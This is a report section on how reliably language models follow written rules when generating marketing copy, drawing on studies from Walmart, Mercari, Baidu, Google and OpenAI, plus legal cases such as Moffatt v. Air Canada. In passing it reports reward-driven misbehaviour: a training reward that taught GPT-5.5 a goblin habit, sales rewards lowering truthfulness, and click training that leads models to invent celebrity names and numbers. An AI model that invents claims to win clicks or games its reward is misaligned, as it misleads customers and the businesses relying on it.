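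In *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026), researchers at Capital One tested a reviewer that checks drafts against a bank's marketing rules. One example draft offers a checking account with no monthly fee for the first six months but doesn't state when the fee will start, as the matching rule requires. This violation is easy to overlook because it is an omission.

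The reviewer first picks the 50 rules most likely to apply out of 460, which saves computing time but drops about one in nine of the relevant rules. A small Llama model then checks whether the draft breaks each of those 50 rules.

The researchers created test data by having a language model insert a violation into a draft and then remove it in another version. Half of the test cases contained a violation. The best model, which had 3 billion parameters and was trained to reason in writing, classified 66.5% of the cases correctly. It found 74% of the violations, but 36% of the cases it flagged contained none. Most of the other model versions were right about half the time, no better than chance. One found 92% of the violations, but only because it flagged almost everything.

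The even split makes the best result look more useful than it would be in practice. The model flagged about 41% of the compliant cases, as calculated from these figures. In a set of 1,000 texts with the rejection rate of Amazon's review, it would catch about 21 of 28 bad texts and wrongly flag around 400 compliant ones. A larger current model would probably do much better, but Purpura and colleagues did not test one. They intend the tool to assist human reviewers and warn that its results depend on how closely the synthetic data resembles real marketing.

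### First drafts at Walmart

Walmart has published pass rates for text before any revision, which come closer to measuring how well a model follows its prompt. *LLM-driven Constrained Copy Generation through Iterative Refinement* (Vasudevan, Akhavizadegan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company generates text for banners on its website. The prompt covers length, topic, tone and brand rules, and the model writes 10 to 20 versions at a time.

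Code first makes the corrections that don't require the model, such as changing "and" to "&" or removing a final period. The text then goes through a series of checks, in which code measures length and model judges assess tone and other qualities. At the first failure, the system sends the text back to the model with an instruction for fixing that fault. It discards any text that still fails after one or two revisions, and copywriters and lawyers review the rest.

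| Banner | Texts | First drafts that passed every check | Passed after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users, free delivery | 100 | 41.0% | 65.0% |
| New users, free shipping | 100 | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| Returning users, free delivery | 180 | 46.1% | 78.3% |
| Returning users, free shipping | 220 | 30.5% | 66.4% |
| Free trials for particular groups | 437 | 41.2% | 57.4% |

In every campaign, fewer than half of the first drafts passed, even with the automatic corrections. The free shipping banners did worse than the free delivery ones, which the researchers attribute to more complex brand rules. In the campaign for returning users, where headers had limits of 30 to 40 characters, length accounted for 72% of the failures for free delivery and 57% for free shipping. The study dates from April 2025, so a current model would probably pass more often.

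The researchers also added a rule that texts for new users had to address a particular group, such as pet owners, and only 24.8% of first drafts passed. The check for the new rule rejected 122 drafts. Revision fixed that fault in all 122, but only 57 then passed every check. The other 65 failed on length, tone or the description of the offer. Some of these may have had those faults from the start, because the system stops at the first failed check. A shop that revises an advertisement should therefore rerun all its checks, not just the one that failed.

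### Real prompts, tested offline

Newer figures for unfiltered drafts come from the Chinese retailer JD.com. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,861 prompts based on 69 real writing tasks, including product texts, recommendations and customer service replies. The median prompt had about 2,600 tokens, many times the length of Fernhill Audio's prompt. The researchers tested 15 model configurations offline, so none of the replies reached customers.

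Three model judges scored each reply from 0 to 10 on the abilities its task required. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score, 9.58. It scored 9.64 for structure and format and 9.84 for safety and compliance, which covers banned superlatives, invented discounts and mentions of other brands. Most models scored highest on safety and compliance. Turning on reasoning improved length control and JSON, but its effect on style was less consistent.

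Like LIFEBench's length scores, these are averages, not violation rates. Code checked only whether JSON was valid and whether a reply contained extra text before or after the answer. Language models scored length, although they count poorly.

Scoring one ability at a time brought the judges closer to human opinion. When Liang and colleagues asked them for a single overall score, that score matched retail workers' preferences between two replies 78.5% of the time. An unweighted average of separate ability scores matched 82.5% of the time, and an average weighted for each task matched 89.0%. The researchers used only pairs on which the workers agreed, which makes it easier for the judges to match them.

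### Mercari's prompt and stop list

*Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) prints the full prompt that Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, used to generate subject lines with GPT-4o mini. The prompt has much in common with Fernhill Audio's. Each subject line must have 30 to 45 characters, come as JSON, and contain exactly one call to action from a list of five, such as "let's check it out". The prompt also forbids discounts, coupons, misleading health claims and repeated exclamation marks.

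The three example titles the prompt recommends seem to break its length rule. Each has about 20 characters, well below the minimum, unless Mercari counts each full-width Japanese character as two. Examples can influence a model as much as the rule they illustrate, so a shop should run its program checks on the examples in its prompt.

Before sending any emails, Mercari's project managers, engineers and brand staff reviewed three rounds of titles generated from a sample of 1,000 search keywords and item names. They found repetitive phrasing, overly long titles, unnatural Japanese, cut-off words and sensitive items. The engineers then revised the prompt and added a filter for sensitive words. Mercari also used larger models to check quickly whether titles were appropriate, and legal, security and ethics teams reviewed the system.

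The filter removes items with a listed word in their name before the model sees them. This should work better than banning the words in the prompt, because the model is less likely to use a word that isn't in the product details. Mercari updates the list every week.

Stop lists also reject harmless texts. Mercari's examples include a title for "silver carts", wheeled walking aids for older people. The stop list flags it because the Japanese name contains a slang word for "stupid". Another example is a title for merchandise of a comedian whose stage name includes the word for "idiot".

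If generation fails, Mercari's software retries only a few times, to limit costs and send the emails on time. In a test with over a million users, the group with generated titles received 0.9% fewer emails than the group with template titles. Titles that still failed after the last retry could explain this difference, although the paper does not give a cause. The group with generated titles tapped items in the emails 24% more often, but the open rate and overall purchases did not change significantly. Jobson and colleagues do not report how many titles broke a rule.

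### Training the rules in

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of generated search advertisements that passed automatic compliance screening at the Chinese search company Baidu. An older model reached 73.0%. Its successor, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with corrections applied to its output, reached 82.7%. The newest version, trained with reinforcement learning, reached 93.98%, so about 6% of its advertisements still failed.

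The training rewards texts for length, format, relevance, correctness and predicted sales, and penalizes repetition and risky claims. If a text contains a blacklisted word, the penalty applies to the exact token that caused it. Because the training drew on past violations, the model may partly have learned what this screening system rejects. The rates therefore show what training can achieve on one platform, and are not a good guide to what a shop can achieve with a prompt alone.

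Wang and colleagues also added the rewards one at a time. A version rewarded only for length and format scored 0.881 on a combined measure of correctness, relevance and low risk. Adding a reward for predicted sales lowered this score to 0.658, much as rewards for persuasion made models less truthful in the controlled experiments. Adding a direct reward for correctness, relevance and low risk raised the score to 0.935 but lowered predicted sales.

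In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) explored using clicks to train the model that writes push notifications for Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They found that celebrity names and specific numbers attract clicks, so training on clicks can teach a model to invent them. The live system instead generates several versions of each notification, and a second model chooses the one it predicts will get the most clicks. The click-through rate rose by 14% where the new texts replaced old ones, but the paper does not report how often the new texts contained invented facts or broke rules.

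Such omissions are common, because companies choose which results to publish and have more reason to report extra clicks than broken rules. Most systems described in papers also worked well enough to launch. Published compliance rates are therefore probably higher than those of a typical business.

### Google's text guidelines

Google lets advertisers set rules for AI-generated text in Performance Max, an automated type of campaign, and in Search campaigns that use AI Max, an optional set of AI features. It introduced these text guidelines in September 2025 and opened them to all advertisers on February 26, 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). Google's *Use text guidelines with Performance Max and Search campaigns (beta)* describes two kinds of rule, and Google's developer documentation gives the character limits.

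| | Term exclusions | Messaging restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Exact words or phrases | Instructions in plain language |
| Example | "Cheap" | "Don't imply our products are discounted." |
| Maximum per campaign | 25 | 40 |
| Maximum length | 30 characters | 300 characters |
| Other languages | Not covered | Covered |

The table reflects the distinction between banned strings and banned ideas. Excluding "cheap" does not block its Japanese equivalent, while an English restriction on discounts also applies to German and Dutch texts. Excluding "$" does not keep out prices either, and Google says "Shoes for less than $50" could still appear. The page doesn't explain why, but exclusions cover whole words or phrases, and the "$" in "$50" is only part of a word. Google recommends the restriction "Don't generate assets with prices" instead.

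Restrictions must be hard requirements. Google lists "Mention free shipping whenever possible" as ineffective because the model cannot handle optional guidance. This is probably because restrictions work at least partly as a filter. The developer documentation lists only one supported type, a "restriction-based exclusion", and a filter needs a rule that clearly separates acceptable texts from unacceptable ones. An advertisement that doesn't mention free shipping might still comply with "whenever possible". Google does accept a rule that any text with a discount must include "T&C apply", and it does not show texts that break this rule.

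New guidelines also apply to texts that Google has already generated. Google stops running those that don't comply and marks them as removed. A badly chosen guideline, such as one that is too broad, can remove many good texts and make a campaign less effective even if Google applies it perfectly.

Google advises advertisers to put each requirement in a separate restriction and add an example, such as "$45/night" for a ban on prices. It warns against vague aims such as "My ads should bring joy" and against setting different rules for headlines and descriptions. Fernhill Audio could exclude the word "cheap" and enter its bans on prices, competitors and urgency as three restrictions. Its rule requiring exactly one call to action would be harder to transfer, because Google generates headlines and descriptions separately and then combines them.

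### AI Brief and the missing violation rate

Google announced AI Brief on April 30, 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable. It lets advertisers instruct its advertising system in their own words. Google's *AI Max Turns 1 with new ways to steer performance* describes three kinds of instruction. Advertisers use messaging guidelines to specify what ads should and shouldn't contain, matching guidelines to specify which searches to target or avoid, and audience guidelines to adapt the message to particular groups. Text guidelines did not support audience instructions. When an advertiser starts using AI Brief, its existing text guidelines become messaging guidelines.

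AI Brief is available first in English for AI Max for Search. Google's product page, *AI Brief*, lists "focus on my fall collection" among the possible instructions, so advertisers can request a subject as well as ban one. The system shows sample texts and searches before the campaign starts. Advertisers may notice a misunderstood instruction in these samples, but a few samples are unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in a hundred texts.

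Google guarantees that text disclaimers, a feature for businesses that must include certain wording by law, will always appear, but it describes AI Brief, announced at the same time, only as a way to "steer" the system. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Max Adds New Brief And Text Disclaimer Controls* recommends checking both in practice.

Google gives no violation rate for text guidelines or AI Brief in its documentation or announcements. As evidence that text guidelines work, Google cited the carmaker BYD, which gained 24% more leads at a 26% lower cost. PPC Land notes that Google did not specify the period or the basis for comparison. The figures also don't show whether the texts followed BYD's rules.

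Advertisers can find the generated texts in Google's asset reports and count the violations. If Fernhill Audio read a random sample of 300 texts and found no prices, the true violation rate would probably be below 1%.

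## Case reports of rules that failed or were added as repairs

Case reports can't show how often rules fail, and the failures that become public tend to be funny or expensive. People are more likely to share a reply about software that mentions goblins than an advertisement that sounds slightly too excited.

### OpenAI's ban on goblins

The best-documented case of a company adding a prohibition to a system prompt as a repair comes from OpenAI, which published the instructions for Codex, its coding tool, in April 2026. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instructions prohibited GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Ars Technica's *OpenAI Codex system prompt includes explicit directive to "never talk about goblins"* (2026) reported that the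 ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the habit arose. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, with a system prompt instruction to use playful language. OpenAI encouraged that style with a reinforcement learning reward that turned out to favor creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward tended to be higher for replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other replies to the same problem.

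The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. But during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to samples with it. OpenAI suggests that some of the rewarded replies later became fine-tuning examples, which made the model still more likely to use the words. It found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. This explanation fits the evidence, but OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the reward, which would be the most direct test.

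OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, and the company added the ban "to mitigate" the problem.

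This rule existed because the model already had the habit, and it had to work against that habit in every reply. A ban in a prompt leaves the trained model unchanged, so it helps only in products that include it. The model-comparison site Arena, which had no such instruction, also recorded a rise in creature words with GPT-5.5. Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026) reports that the rise was clearest when the model was not using its high-thinking mode. A shop that sends its own prompt to a model would get the habit without the ban.

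The problem began when OpenAI trained the model to follow a request for a playful style, and the model also learned a particular set of words. A shop's list of banned words, written for one model, may therefore miss words that the next one overuses. After changing models, the shop should check a sample of new advertisements for recurring words.

OpenAI does not report how often the ban worked. One software developer posted a GPT-5.5 reply about a "little perf gremlin", and an OpenAI engineer answered, "I thought we fixed this sorry." The exchange shows that the problem persisted after at least one attempted fix, but not whether the prompt for that reply included the ban.

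*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test that used too few samples to settle much. The test put the same questions to five GPT models ten times each, with and without the Codex instructions. When asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times without the instructions and never with them. When asked for a creature starting with "G", GPT-5.4 never answered "goblin" without the instructions but answered it three times with them. The ban permits that answer because the question is about creatures.

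GPT-5.5, the model the ban was for, did not mention goblins in any of these answers, with or without the instructions. The author took the results as evidence that the cause was not in training, but OpenAI found that it was.

A better test would be easy to run, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins but keeps the other instructions. Running a few hundred ordinary coding tasks with each version and counting the creature words would give the missing rate.

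### Instructions to avoid em dashes

Using the em dash, the long dash that many readers take as a sign of AI writing, is another trained habit. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that if users tell ChatGPT in their custom instructions not to use em dashes, "it finally does what it's supposed to do". Custom instructions are preferences that a user saves for all conversations. According to heise's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI's own post said only that ChatGPT was now better at avoiding em dashes when told to.

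Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out that OpenAI had not changed how often ChatGPT uses em dashes by default. Some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT using them despite instructions not to. Five months later, the Codex instructions that banned mentions of goblins also restricted em dashes, which suggests that OpenAI still considered a written rule necessary.

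One complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, describes the same failure in more detail. The user writes that ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed the rule and then broke it in the same conversation. Each confirmation was only more generated text and did not affect later replies.

In *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, another user offers a longer prompt as a remedy, with a small test. GPT-4o used five em dashes in one essay and eight in another without the prompt, and a different ChatGPT persona used none in two essays with it. The persona changed along with the prompt, so the test can't show which of them helped. GPT-4o is also older than the model behind Altman's announcement, so the essays don't show how well the new version works.

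In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured the effect of banning em dashes. Four models wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics under three sets of instructions. The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | No restriction | No Markdown | No Markdown and no em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
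| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |

In essays of about 5,000 words, GPT-4.1 used 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words without restrictions and 6.97 when told not to use any. The lower rate was still above the average of 3.23 in eight published essays by human writers. With the same ban, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 12.91 to zero. The samples were small and the rule was in the user's message, so the exact rates may not carry over to a shop's system prompt.

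The two models that obeyed the ban completely differed in how often they used em dashes without it. GPT-5.4 rarely used them, which suggests a change in training. Claude Opus 4.6 used them about as often as DeepSeek V3 but stopped when told to. Whether a ban holds therefore depends on both semantic pressure (the chance that a model would use a word without the rule) and how well the model has learned to follow such instructions.

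Freeburg traces the em dash habit to Markdown, which uses dashes to mark lists and divisions. On this account, a model trained on a lot of Markdown keeps using the one kind of dash that ordinary prose allows. The direct evidence is thin. Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words before it was trained to follow instructions, and none afterward. The cause matters little to a shop, because a program can find every em dash in a finished advertisement.

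Complaints about such habits are useful for deciding what to test. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research and user discussions up to October 1, 2026, and warns that several complaints in one thread may reflect a shared impression instead of independent observations. There were few comparable measurements for the newest models, and users disagreed about them.

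Wu and colleagues also describe a change that could make a careful test out of date within days. The Chinese company Xiaomi released its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and three days later replaced it under the same name with a version that repeated itself less. Xiaomi announced the change, which was meant to fix repeated actions by AI agents, not a writing habit. Still, a shop that tested its rules on September 24 would have been using a different model on September 26 without changing its settings. Repeating a small test regularly would help detect such changes.

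### Refusals published as product names

In January 2024, shoppers found products on Amazon whose names were refusals from an OpenAI model. *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names* (Tangermann) gives the example of a dresser whose name began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request" and ended with "users-Brown", probably because the seller's software had automatically added the color to the model's output. One product description still had "task 1" and "task 2" in brackets where the product's uses should have been.

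ChannelX's *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request* (2024) reported that sellers were using AI to write thousands of titles and descriptions and publishing them without catching the errors, on eBay as well as Amazon. Amazon removed the misleading titles and said it was improving its review systems, according to OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024).

The sellers' prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell which rules they contained. The model may have been following a rule when it refused. Business Insider quoted a refusal that appeared as the name of what looked like a hose. The stated reason was that the task required using trademarked brand names, against OpenAI's policy. Whether or not that description of the policy was correct, the failure customers saw happened later, when software treated the refusal as a product name.

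A better-worded prompt might have prevented some of the refusals, but any that remained would still have been published. Constrained decoding would not have helped much either, since a refusal is valid text for a "headline" field. A search for "OpenAI" or "I cannot" would have caught the names quoted in the press. Fernhill Audio's 30-character limit would have caught them too, if a program checked it. The cases are nearly three years old and are weak evidence of how often current models refuse such tasks, but software that publishes every reply would still publish a refusal.

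### Who answers for generated text

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction within a week of the first purchase, but did not get it.

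Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the company's website, and the company was responsible for everything there. The link to the correct page did not help Air Canada, since customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

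*A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, though the case is often told as a failure of AI. Air Canada had a policy on late requests, but the decision does not record whether anyone had given the chatbot a rule to follow it. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the policy page would have exposed the contradiction. The case is therefore good evidence, though from only one small-claims tribunal, of who pays when a chatbot misstates a company's terms, but it is no evidence of how reliably a language model follows a system prompt.

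Britain's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), takes a similar position on advertisements. Its 2026 guidance, *AI and Deepfakes*, states that the advertiser remains responsible when an AI tool produces something problematic. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says the guidance also applies to automated advertising tools, so a business can't blame the platform that generated its headline.

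In July 2025, the British advertising regulator ruled that an ad for Phlo Technologies had breached the ban on advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. A Dynamic Search Ad, one of Google's automated formats, had generated the headline "Weight Loss Injections". According to Mondaq's *After the ASA upholds complaints against Nike, Lacoste and Superdry*, the regulator emphasized that using an automated format did not excuse the breach.

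The headline broke a legal rule, but it is unclear whether a language model wrote the headline or whether Phlo had given Google any instructions. Google did not introduce its text guidelines for advertisers until two months after the ruling. A list of banned medicine names would have missed the headline, which names no medicine, so the company would have needed to check the headline's meaning. Mondaq warns of a similar risk that generated versions of an advertisement could add "sustainable" or drop a necessary qualification from an environmental claim.

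Another ASA ruling, against a seller called Henry's Boots, is even less informative about prompts. The seller's advertisements claimed that "Henry" made the boots by hand and that the shop was closing down, but the regulator had seen no evidence of either. The law firm Osborne Clarke presents the ruling as a sign of the regulator's attention to AI in advertising, but that does not establish that a model wrote the claims. The regulator judges the published text and can find a claim misleading without knowing who or what wrote it.

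The Canadian tribunal considered whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, so a record of tests and corrections might help a company defend itself in a similar case. However, a misleading advertisement breaches the British advertising rules even if the system prompt prohibited the misleading claim.
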